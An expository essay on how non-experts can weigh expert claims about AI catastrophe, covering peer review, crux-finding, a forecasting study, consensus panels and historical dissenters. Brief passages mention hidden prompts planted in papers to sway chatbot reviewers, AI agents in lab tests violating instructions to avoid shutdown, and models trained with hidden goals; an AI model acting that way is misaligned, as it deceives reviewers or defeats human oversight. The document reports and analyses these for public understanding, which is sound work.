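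Skipping peer review means much less in machine learning, where researchers usually post their papers online as preprints before review. According to the publication Transformer, people in the field have usually seen a major paper by the time a conference presents it. Reviewing is hard and unpaid, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. ICML, a leading conference, has condemned this and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that ask a chatbot for a favorable review. Even conscientious reviewers often disagree. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, another leading conference, gave 882 submissions to two separate sets of reviewers, who reached different decisions on 23% of them. Each set rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

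If 60% of reliable sources in machine learning and 80% of unreliable ones rely on unreviewed work, the likelihood ratio is 3/4. Learning that a source relies on such work would then lower the probability that it is reliable from 50% to only 43%.

### Thorstad's criticism and the reply that review is too slow

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2023 that effective altruists need much more peer review. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and its donors fund much of the research on AI catastrophe. Effective altruists publish much of their most influential work on blogs and forums. Readers can comment there, but Thorstad thinks this is a poor substitute for review:

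- the comments come after publication, when the work may already have influenced people;
- few of the commenters have spent years studying the subject;
- the forums often favor the movement's usual views;
- nobody who comments can reject the work or insist on changes.

Open Philanthropy sometimes pays experts to review a report before it appears, but Thorstad says it tends to tell the author who the reviewers are. He had never heard of it scrapping a report after bad reviews. He also says that critics of Conjecture, an AI safety company, called most of its public research low-quality and suggested that it introduce internal peer review. Conjecture called the critique a hit piece and, by Thorstad's account, declined to answer it in detail. A journal editor can refuse to publish authors who dismiss their reviewers in this way.

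Much of Thorstad's evidence that peer review works is that academics believe in it. In one survey, 93% of researchers disagreed that it is unnecessary, but people who have built their careers under peer review may overrate it. Thorstad published his criticism on a blog without peer review, and he warns that a typical post takes him about four hours, compared with four months for a paper. Readers can still check the criticism's main factual claims, such as who may comment on a forum.

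Skipping academic venues has caused at least one visible problem. Many newcomers to AI safety work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how the parts inside a model produce its behavior. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, have complained that these newcomers tend to rediscover existing methods. A reviewer who knew the older work could have pointed this out.

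The usual reply is that review takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI risk, gives the example of a randomized trial by METR in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When METR began to study tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on, because they didn't want to do their normal work without AI. The experiment no longer worked, and the earlier result was about tools that people had already replaced.

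Planned Obsolescence warns that science's slow standards could be fatal with AI, but still defends them because strangers can check whether a scientist followed a rule more easily than they can judge the scientist's character. It also predicts that if governments demanded less scientific evidence, vaccine bans would be a more likely result than good AI regulation.

Speed is a good reason to publish before review, but not to avoid review altogether, since an author can post a preprint and submit it to a conference the same week. A measurement of this year's models may be useless by next year, but an argument about how any superhuman system would behave can wait three months. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not using academic venues: they already work with everyone they want to talk to,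 they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are busy and don't want to write them. The first reason should worry a layperson most, because it means the researchers aren't looking for critics they don't already know.

### Reasoning transparency

In place of peer review, AI safety researchers often use other kinds of openness, such as explaining how sure they are and what would change their minds. These practices show an author's reasoning but don't submit it to anyone who can reject it. They may still help a layperson, depending on how much the layperson can check, what consequences the author would face for a false statement, and whether critics from outside the author's circle examine the work.

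Reasoning transparency means stating how a conclusion was reached, how confident the author is and which evidence carries the weight. Luke Muehlhauser wrote a guide to it for Open Philanthropy in December 2017. He thinks readers of any analysis want to know how far it should change their minds, and that scientific papers often leave this unclear. A paper may say little about how confident its authors are in each claim, or cite an entire book without a page number. He makes three main recommendations:

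- open with a summary of the conclusions, with links to the sections that argue for them;
- indicate which arguments or pieces of evidence matter most;
- indicate how confident you are in each major claim, and what support you have for it.

Authors can express confidence in words such as "likely", or as a probability if the claim is important enough. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser wrote that he had found about 70 systematic reviews and thought the list was fairly complete. He added in a footnote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five reviews of a specified kind, a claim that a librarian could test.

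Muehlhauser lists 18 kinds of support an author can have for a claim. They range from careful study of research the author is qualified to assess to a source the author can't remember. He estimates that a better way to measure sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million to develop, then says his numbers come from vague memories of conversations. In his report on consciousness, he warns that he already held its four key assumptions when he began. He came away more convinced of them, and says confirmation bias may be the reason.

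A claim can meet this standard even if no outsider can examine its support. One of Muehlhauser's examples is Open Philanthropy's judgment that there may be no clear way to build an advanced AI agent that avoids certain problems. According to a footnote, the reasoning "cannot be easily summarized" and comes from reading and many informal conversations. This disclosure is honest, and it shows laypeople that they would be relying on Open Philanthropy's word.

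Laypeople can check whether a summary matches the report and whether a cited source says what the author claims. An author who misquotes a source risks embarrassment, because any reader might look it up. But nobody can tell whether the author read a study carefully or skimmed it, so a false statement about that carries no such risk. Good links and clear claims also make it easier for outside critics to find mistakes, as titotal did in the AI 2027 model, but no critic is obliged to look for them.

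The author also decides how much to disclose. *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* says that Open Philanthropy doesn't aim to share all or nearly all of the reasoning behind its decisions, but considers this a suitable goal for GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public. GiveWell's review of one malaria charity had 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thinks most analysts shouldn't go that far.

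### Epistemic status notes

An epistemic status note is a short statement, usually at the top of a blog post, about how far readers should trust what follows. In a full note, the author states their confidence, the effort behind the post and the basis for its claims, as in "Epistemic status: 70% confident in the main conclusion. I spent two days on this, read five of the twenty papers I cite, and have no training in computer security." A note such as "Epistemic status: fairly confident, but I could be wrong" is uninformative because it could be attached to almost any prediction.

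Sabien's *Double Crux*, an essay that teaches a method for resolving disagreements, is a good real example. Its note begins with "Preliminary/tentative". Sabien then says that the ideas behind the method are well understood but limited in scope, and that extending them to every kind of disagreement relies on informal theories and has had only some preliminary success. Readers learn which part of the essay is well supported and which isn't, although Sabien gives no number in the note and doesn't say how much work went into testing the method.

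Stating probabilities as numbers helps because people use the same words differently. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked for the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write that an event was a "serious possibility", but the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

A layperson can check very little of what an author's note at the top of a post says, apart from a claimed qualification or whether the post sounds more certain than the note. Nobody can verify that the author spent two days on the post. An admission such as "I only skimmed the papers" deserves some trust if it makes readers take the post less seriously. But some readers admire humility, and for them the admission may make the author seem more honest and the post more believable. The note also gives the author an excuse if the conclusion turns out to be wrong. A probability is harder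 to use as an excuse, because once an author has given enough of them, readers can compare them with what happened.

A note saying that a post is tentative doesn't bring in outside critics, and may even discourage them. Someone who could refute the post may not bother after reading the note, although other people may go on citing the post without mentioning that it was tentative.

### Stated cruxes

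A crux is more useful to critics, because it tells them which claim they would have to refute. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, teaches a method called double crux for finding a claim that would change both people's minds. Suppose one person believes A and the other believes not-A. They look for a claim B that they also disagree about, such that the first would give up A on learning that B was false, and the second would accept A on learning that B was true. The search might go like this:

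1. **They find a disagreement.** Ana thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI will seize control from people by 2050. Ben thinks the chance is under 1%.
2. **They make it precise.** They agree that AI has seized control if no government can switch it off.
3. **They look for cruxes.** Each writes a list of reasons separately. Ana has written that an AI could hide dangerous goals from its developers, and Ben has written that tests would expose such goals before release.
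4. **They imagine being wrong.** Ana would accept Ben's estimate if she learned that the tests worked. Ben realizes that he would accept Ana's only if an AI could fool the best available tests, so they reword the crux.
5. **They repeat the search until they reach something testable.** They settle on an experiment in which one team trains a hidden goal into a model and a second team tries to discover it. Ana expects the second team to fail, and Ben expects it to succeed.

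CFAR counts this as progress even before anyone runs the experiment, because Ana and Ben now agree about what its result would mean. But CFAR says its advice on finding cruxes is the weakest part of the method. Some people have no single crux. They may have eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough, so refuting one changes nothing. Two novices can also spend hours comparing their existing beliefs when they should be reading a textbook. One reader of Sabien's essay complained of having been in such a discussion and compared it to people who know no medicine debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly.

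Authors can also state a crux in print, for example by writing that they would stop expecting an AI takeover if a certain test came out well by 2028. Laypeople can check whether the test came out well and whether the author changed their mind. An author who didn't change their mind after a good result has to explain why, so a false crux can be embarrassing. But authors can easily name a crux that will almost certainly never be tested, such as an AI killing a million people by next year. People who argue to win also have a reason to hide their cruxes. Sabien describes burying the real one in a list of eleven supporting points so that an opponent wastes time on the others.

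### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The most thorough search for cruxes about AI risk was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 concerned and skeptical participants in April and May 2023. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who, in the institute's 2022 tournament, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

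The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group. On these calls they summarized each other's views, then looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers could change their minds. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked for longer forecasts on four.

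For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 would be if it happened. The definition of existential catastrophe was strict. It required extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The organizers then calculated what each participant should believe if the event did not happen:

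P(catastrophe | no event) = [P(catastrophe) − P(event) × P(catastrophe | event)] / [1 − P(event)]

One concerned participant, whom the organizers call Riley, put the chance of catastrophe at 30%. Riley gave a 55% chance that METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. That finding would raise Riley's estimate to 35%, so its absence should lower the estimate to (30% − 0.55 × 35%) / 0.45, or about 24%. A skeptic called Flint, who started at 1.1%, gave the finding a 1% chance and would move only to 1.3% if it happened. The gap between their estimates would grow from 28.9 percentage points to 33.7 with the finding and shrink to 22.8 without it.

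The table shows the median answers to some of the questions. At the start, the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 25% among the concerned and 0.1% among the skeptics.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned) | Chance of the event (skeptics) | Catastrophe if it happens (concerned) | Catastrophe if it happens (skeptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
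| Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution for aligning AI with human goals | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

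The METR finding would make the median skeptic ten times as worried, but the concerned group's median would stay at 25%. Some in that group thought the finding would show that AI was dangerous, while others thought it would push governments to act.

Each group's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would become more worried if superforecasters did, but the median skeptic's view wouldn't change at all if the safety researchers became less worried. This fits Nguyen's account of how people use their own beliefs to choose experts. It also makes these cruxes less useful to a novice, who would first have to decide which group to trust.

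Some popular topics, such as faster economic growth in the United States or a legal requirement to test AI before release, made no difference to the median person's estimate of the risk in either group. Progress in mathematics mattered little too. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, and would put the risk at 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. A novice therefore has little reason to expect that the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem has changed these skeptics' minds.

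The skeptics could not have expected large changes anyway. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

After eight weeks, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typo. The skeptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose.

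The two groups could summarize each other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. But the skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

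Researchers in other adversarial collaborations report changing their minds somewhat more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of participants said they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. The researchers could test most of these disputes with experiments, while the participants in the AI project had to wait until 2030. A layperson who sees experts still disagreeing about AI after years of debate shouldn't assume one side has refused to listen.

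Nobody seems to have tested whether authors who practice reasoning transparency, write epistemic status notes or state their cruxes are right more often than authors who don't. Sabien writes that double crux "has yet to receive formal study". A novice can therefore only guess at the likelihood ratios for these practices. The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to check after 2030 whether its participants changed their estimates as they had predicted. The public won't be able to hold individual participants accountable, because the institute published their forecasts under aliases.

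## Expert consensus and the bodies that assess it

The experts who argued about AI risk for eight weeks barely narrowed their disagreement, and a layperson cannot settle the dispute by judging them one at a time. Under Anderson's fourth test, laypeople instead consider the whole field and accept what the vast majority of trustworthy experts agree on. But experts can agree because each has examined the evidence or because they have all listened to the same person.

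### When a second opinion adds anything

Suppose a novice learns that an expert, X, believes a hypothesis H, and then that a second expert, Y, believes it too. In Goldman's analysis, the likelihood ratio for the pair is

[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

The first fraction is the value of X's opinion alone. Y's opinion adds to it only if the second fraction is greater than 1, which requires that

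P(Y believes H | X does, H true) > P(Y believes H | X does, H false)

A guru's disciples accept whatever the guru says with probability 1, whether it is true or false, so their agreement is worthless as evidence. The same holds for someone who accepts 80% of X's true claims and 80% of X's false ones, because 0.8/0.8, like 1/1, equals 1. Even a thousand such people would add nothing. But if Y would accept H from X 80% of the time when H is true and only 40% of the time when it is false, Y's agreement doubles the odds that H is true.

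Goldman describes two ways for Y to meet this condition. Y may reach H without X's help, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or Y may listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and find that those objections fail. Scientists who learn from each other can therefore still count as separate sources of evidence, provided they would have caught some of each other's mistakes. When a field is divided, Goldman warns novices against simply siding with the larger group, because the smaller one may be more reliable or more independent.

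Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that it isn't generally true that non-independent opinions add nothing, and offers a qualified defense of going by the number of experts on each side. A follower's opinion can be informative. Suppose half the experts in a field are good and answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while the other half guess. A novice who can't tell which kind of expert X is should be 70% confident in X's answer. Y knows nothing about the question, but is a fair judge of people and follows 80% of the good experts and 20% of the guessers. If Y follows X, the chance that X is good rises from 50% to 80%, and the novice's confidence in X's answer should rise to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

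Goldman's inequality holds in this case because Y is more likely to follow X when X is right. Goldman's example of slavish disciples makes such cases easy to overlook. A third person who follows X only because Y does would add nothing. Economists call this kind of copying, in which people follow those before them instead of using their own knowledge, an information cascade. Coady draws on the economists' work to explain what is right in Goldman's argument.

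A novice still has to find out how independent the experts are, and Levy thinks this takes expertise. Scientists have to depend on one another, as the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example did, but the right amount of dependence varies by field, and only people who know the field can tell when it is excessive. People who reject climate science exploit this by dismissing the consensus as groupthink. Levy is probably right about the finer judgments, but some facts about independence are easy to see, such as whether two laboratories collected their own data or whether one report cites the other.

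### What makes a consensus trustworthy

The philosopher Boaz Miller argued in 2013 that people should trust a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Researchers may also agree by luck, because they share a bias, or because they have united against a common opponent. Miller proposed three conditions that make these other explanations unlikely:

- the researchers share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so they mean the same thing by the claim they accept;
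- several different kinds of evidence appear to support the claim;
- the people who agree are socially diverse, for example in their politics, nationality or type of employer.

Human-caused warming meets all three conditions. Thermometers, satellites, ice cores and the physics of greenhouse gases all support it, and scientists from countries with opposed interests accept it. The claim that AI will probably escape human control does badly on the second condition, since the evidence consists mostly of theoretical arguments and tests on weaker systems. It also has trouble with the first, because when two researchers both expect "loss of control", one may mean an agent that ignores an instruction to stop and the other a permanent takeover.

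Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, argues in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) that a scientific claim will last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as a fact, without hedging, and if they form a large, international and diverse community. By this standard, laypeople can be sure that smoking causes cancer. According to Vickers, scientists have never overturned a claim that met the standard. However, few scientific communities were large and international before the middle of the 20th century, so scientists have not had long to overturn most of the claims that qualify.

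Researchers can feasibly check whether a claim reaches the threshold. In June 2023 Vickers and colleagues emailed 20,085 scientists in 12 countries to ask whether science had established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About a third replied, roughly twice the response rate of the AI Impacts survey. No survey has found anything close to 95% agreement that AI will cause a catastrophe, or that it won't. A claim below the threshold may still be true, and Vickers's test doesn't measure how likely that is.

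### How the climate panel writes a report

Counting believers tells a layperson whether scientists agree on one sentence, but a government planning sea walls needs to know how far the sea will rise and how sure scientists are. Consensus assessment bodies answer such questions by reviewing a whole literature. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which 195 governments belong to. It does no research of its own. Each of its main reports goes through five stages:

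1. Governments agree on an outline, then governments and observer organizations nominate authors. Scientists whom the governments have elected to lead the panel choose among the nominees. For the latest full assessment they chose 721 people from 2,858, aiming for a mix of countries and specialties as well as expertise.
2. The authors, who are unpaid, write chapters on what published research has found. The 2021 volume on the physical science had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 works.
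3. Experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can take part. The authors must answer each comment, and separate review editors check that they do. The 2021 volume drew 78,007 comments, which the panel published with the authors' replies.
4. The authors attach standard terms to their main findings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Where they can't give a probability, they rate their confidence from "very low" to "very high", depending on how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree.
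5. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with authors present to make sure that it stays consistent with the chapters.

The third stage makes agreement among the authors more informative, because critics have had a chance to find mistakes and readers can see how the authors responded. The fourth lets laypeople who don't understand the research see which findings are weak. But the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers took the term "very likely" to mean something much closer to 50% than the panel intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

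The fifth stage carries the most political risk. In 2014 governments removed figures from a summary because the figures grouped countries' emissions by income, which some governments thought might affect treaty negotiations. The figures stayed in the longer report, so anyone could see what was missing. But a government that has approved every line of a summary can't easily dismiss it afterwards.

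### Errors in both directions

The panel's 2007 report included the false claim that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The error came to public attention soon after the release of the East Anglia emails, and in 2010 the United Nations and the panel asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council judged the process successful overall, but found that the authors had not adequately dealt with reviewers' comments questioning the passage on glaciers. It also criticized authors for expressing high confidence in statements too vague to be wrong.

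The council recommended a stronger role for review editors, more consistent language about uncertainty and a strict conflict-of-interest policy, which the panel lacked until it adopted one in 2011. Even with thousands of reviewers, a mistake may go uncorrected after some of them have noticed it.

The glacier claim exaggerated a danger, but assessments may more often understate dangers. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend towards "least drama". Scientists value restraint and fear accusations of alarmism, so they hesitate longer over a dramatic finding than over a mild one. A body that needs many people to agree may also leave out whatever they can't agree on. In 2007 the climate panel projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. This range didn't allow for ice flowing faster from Greenland and Antarctica in the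 future, because the published research gave no basis for estimating it. The panel stated this in its summary, but many readers probably remembered only the numbers. Its 2013 report included an estimate for the ice and projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimeters.

Measurements of sea level support the argument. In 2012 Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found that the sea had been rising about 60% faster than the panel's best estimate. They also found that temperatures had risen about as fast as projected, so laypeople shouldn't assume that everything will turn out worse than the panel expects.

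### The International AI Safety Report

There are now two international assessments of AI. The older one began with the governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed. Bengio chairs the project, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Governments advise the experts, who have the final say over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

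The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. According to the report, current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without help. The report also notes that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, but this doesn't tell a layperson how many experts hold each view or how strong the evidence for each is.

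Bengio has warned publicly about extinction, so he is an unusual choice to chair a neutral assessment. A skeptic could reasonably worry that he influences which topics get the most space. But advisers from many governments see the drafts, and a chair who wanted only to spread alarm would be unlikely to let the writers say that today's systems can't yet escape control.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 experts for it. They came from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026). The General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. Bengio also co-chairs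 this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The panel first met in March and released its findings on July 1 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), with a full report to follow in 2027. The members write that they had full discretion over the preliminary report's content and that it represents their "broad consensus", though no member has to endorse every point. They include scientists from the United States, China and Russia, so the report meets Miller's condition of diversity better than a statement from one country's researchers would.

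On loss of control, the panel writes that:

- reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking;
- AI agents already violate instructions in some cases, and in laboratory tests have done so to avoid being shut down;
- the risk of losing control of one or more agents grows significantly as people give them more freedom to act.

The panel gives no probability and doesn't say how far experts disagree about the danger. Bengio said in the United Nations press release (2026) that science can't guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Shein calls this conclusion startling, but it would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were one in two or one in a thousand. A layperson learns from it only that nobody has proved AI safe, which even most skeptics accept. They would have learned much more from one of the climate panel's terms, such as "unlikely".

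Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel smooths over disagreement that its mandate is to document. Their objection is fair on loss of control but not on economics, where the panel sets out the disagreement clearly. It reports estimates of AI's contribution to productivity that start below 1% over ten years, and a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also contrasts American data, in which young workers in exposed occupations lost ground, with Danish data that show almost no effect.

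Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel criticizes AI companies for assessing themselves and then relies on evidence from those companies and organizations close to them. This clearly matters for the panel's statement that AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code, because its only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive. A layperson can find this by following the reference, and can also notice that the panel dates new kinds of jobs from after 1945 in its summary but from after 1940 in its main text. Neither slip affects the findings on control, but a longer review would probably have caught both.

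### Who might influence the panel

Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended a main committee with no direct ties to industry or government, and no more than three people from industry in each working group. Keeping industry employees off the main committee would have excluded some of the few people who know how companies build these systems. The four also can't outvote the other 36, though they might be able to soften a passage when the others want everyone to agree.

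The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel doesn't state how much each gave or publish its members' financial interests. They stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed it, so she is not hostile to the idea. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the United Nations had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A layperson needs to know who has such ties, even though they don't reveal which way a member would lean, since investors can profit from alarm as well as reassurance.

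The European Medicines Agency is more open about its experts' interests than the climate panel is. Tucker and colleagues report that the panel's authors disclose their interests confidentially to a standing committee, while the agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations, recalls that they wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel, and that richer countries fiercely opposed this. The resulting resolution left the panel to write its own rules on matters such as review and conflicts of interest. Panel members have promised not to take instructions from any government. The panel still depends on governments for money and appointments, but no government can delete text from its report.

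| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Governments and observers nominate; elected scientific leaders choose | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers; independent experts write | Secretary-General recommends; General Assembly appoints |
| Time | Six to seven years per assessment | About a year | About three months for the preliminary report |
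| Review | Two rounds, with published comments and replies | Comments from advisers and outside reviewers | Wider consultation with outside experts still to come |
| Confidence | Fixed terms, many with probabilities | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |
| Disagreement | Ranges, and ratings of how far experts agree | Describes opposing views | "Broad consensus", with opposing findings on some topics |
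| Government approval | Line by line for the summary | None | None |

Both AI bodies have given up some scrutiny for speed. An AI assessment that took six years would describe systems that nobody used any more, but an assessment could use confidence terms with fixed meanings and publish replies to reviewers without taking that long. The UN panel could adopt both practices before its full report.

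The two AI reports also provide less evidence together than two unrelated reports would. Bengio leads both, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the earlier report, including on the lack of independent safety testing. Under Goldman's condition, the UN panel's agreement adds evidence only if the panel would have been less likely to agree had the earlier report been wrong. It probably would have been, since most of its members answer to neither Bengio nor his funders and could have objected. But a novice who finds the same claim in both reports should be only a little more confident in it than after reading one.

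### Suspending judgment without assuming safety

Anderson's advice to suspend judgment until experts agree applies to the main question about AI catastrophe, but not to every part of it. According to both assessments, for instance, nobody has a reliable way to keep control of much more autonomous systems. A layperson can accept this while suspending judgment on whether such systems would try to take control, or when anyone will build them.

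People often confuse suspending judgment about a danger with believing that nothing will happen. Someone who suspends judgment thinks the danger may be real, while someone who assumes safety has decided that it isn't and will refuse to spend anything on preventing it.

Suppose that engineers disagree about whether an old dam will fail in the next ten years. The council of the town below can't judge the engineering, and the most it can say is that the chance is somewhere between 1% and 20%. A failure would cost $500 million. Lowering the water level would prevent 80% of failures. If *p* is the chance of a failure, lowering the water saves the town an average of

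*p* × 0.8 × $500 million = *p* × $400 million

which is $4 million if the chance is 1% and $80 million if it is 20%. What the council should do depends on the cost of lowering the water:

| Cost of lowering the water | Worth paying if the chance of failure is above | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.5% | Lower it, wherever the chance lies between 1% and 20% |
| $20 million | 5% | Depends on which engineers are right |
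| $100 million | 25% | Leave it, wherever the chance lies between 1% and 20% |

If acting costs $2 million, the council can act without deciding which engineers to believe. It would refuse to pay even that if it assumed the dam was safe. If acting costs $100 million, the council should leave the water alone, although it still doesn't know that the dam is safe. It needs the engineers to settle their dispute only if the cost is between $4 million and $80 million.

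The same calculation shows which precautions both sides on AI could accept. At the end of the eight-week study, the skeptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. If a precaution halved the risk, the median skeptic should be willing to give up as much as 0.06% of what a catastrophe would destroy, and the median concerned participant as much as 10%. Safety tests that delay a new model by a few weeks might well require a sacrifice below the lower limit. A worldwide ban lasting decades might require one between the two limits, and a layperson would then have to ask which side is right.

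The calculation assumes that the precaution works, which is often disputed. A pause in one country could increase the danger by letting less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. It could also delay new medicines, and the resulting deaths belong in the calculation. If a catastrophe would destroy everything of value in the future, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it seems to justify almost any sacrifice. But the same reasoning would justify ruinous precautions against every disaster anyone could imagine, including disasters that the precautions themselves might cause. The council's range of 1% to 20% was useful because it came from engineers who had studied the dam rather than from someone imagining a disaster.

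Waiting for better evidence makes sense if it will arrive in time and the delay does little harm. The council could lower the water for a year while engineers drilled into the dam, then raise it again if they found the concrete sound. The UN panel warns that evidence about AI might come too late to act on. Doing nothing until experts agree would also reward anyone who could make them seem divided. Tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes while they spent decades persuading the public that scientists still disagreed about whether smoking caused cancer.

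## Scientists who were right and would have failed the tests

A layperson who waits for experts to agree will sometimes ignore a dissenter who is right. Judging dissenters by Anderson's tests can lead to the same mistake, because some people with correct theories work outside their field, publish late or insult their critics. The table applies the tests to five famous cases.

| Dissenter | Claim | Markers that applied during the dispute | Markers that didn't |
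|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred Wegener, 1912–1930 | Continents move | Low rung on the ladder, as a meteorologist judging geology | Published his case and revised it through four editions of a book |
| Ignaz Semmelweis, 1847–1862 | Doctors' unwashed hands cause childbed fever | Published late, left critics unanswered in print, called opponents murderers | Trained in obstetrics and had eminent supporters |
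| Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, 1983–1994 | Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers | Marshall was still a trainee and gave critics an insulting name | Published in a leading journal, shared samples and ran a trial |
| Stanley Prusiner, from 1982 | A protein without genes can be infectious | Almost none | Established neurologist who published in leading journals |
| Lynn Margulis, from 1967 | Parts of complex cells descend from bacteria | Little-known at first | Her discredited views came decades later |

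### Wegener and the moving continents

Alfred Wegener was a respected German scientist, and his book on continental drift was widely discussed. According to the physicist James Trefil, people who think scientists are closed-minded often describe him as an isolated genius whom the establishment ignored. *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007) describes German opinion as ranging from violent rejection to active acceptance. Most geologists elsewhere were hostile, and many attacked Wegener as an outsider, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*. Being an insider didn't help much either. Frank Taylor, an American geologist, had published a similar theory in 1910, and most of his colleagues ignored it.

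Wegener had been reading geology seriously for only about four months when he presented his theory of continental drift in January 1912. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on either side of the Atlantic, and to traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now warm. Trefil thinks scientists were right to reject the theory in the 1930s and 1940s. Nobody knew what could move a continent, and sunken land bridges might have explained the fossils. Wegener also cited measurements that seemed to show Greenland drifting away from Europe, but their margin of error was larger than the movement.

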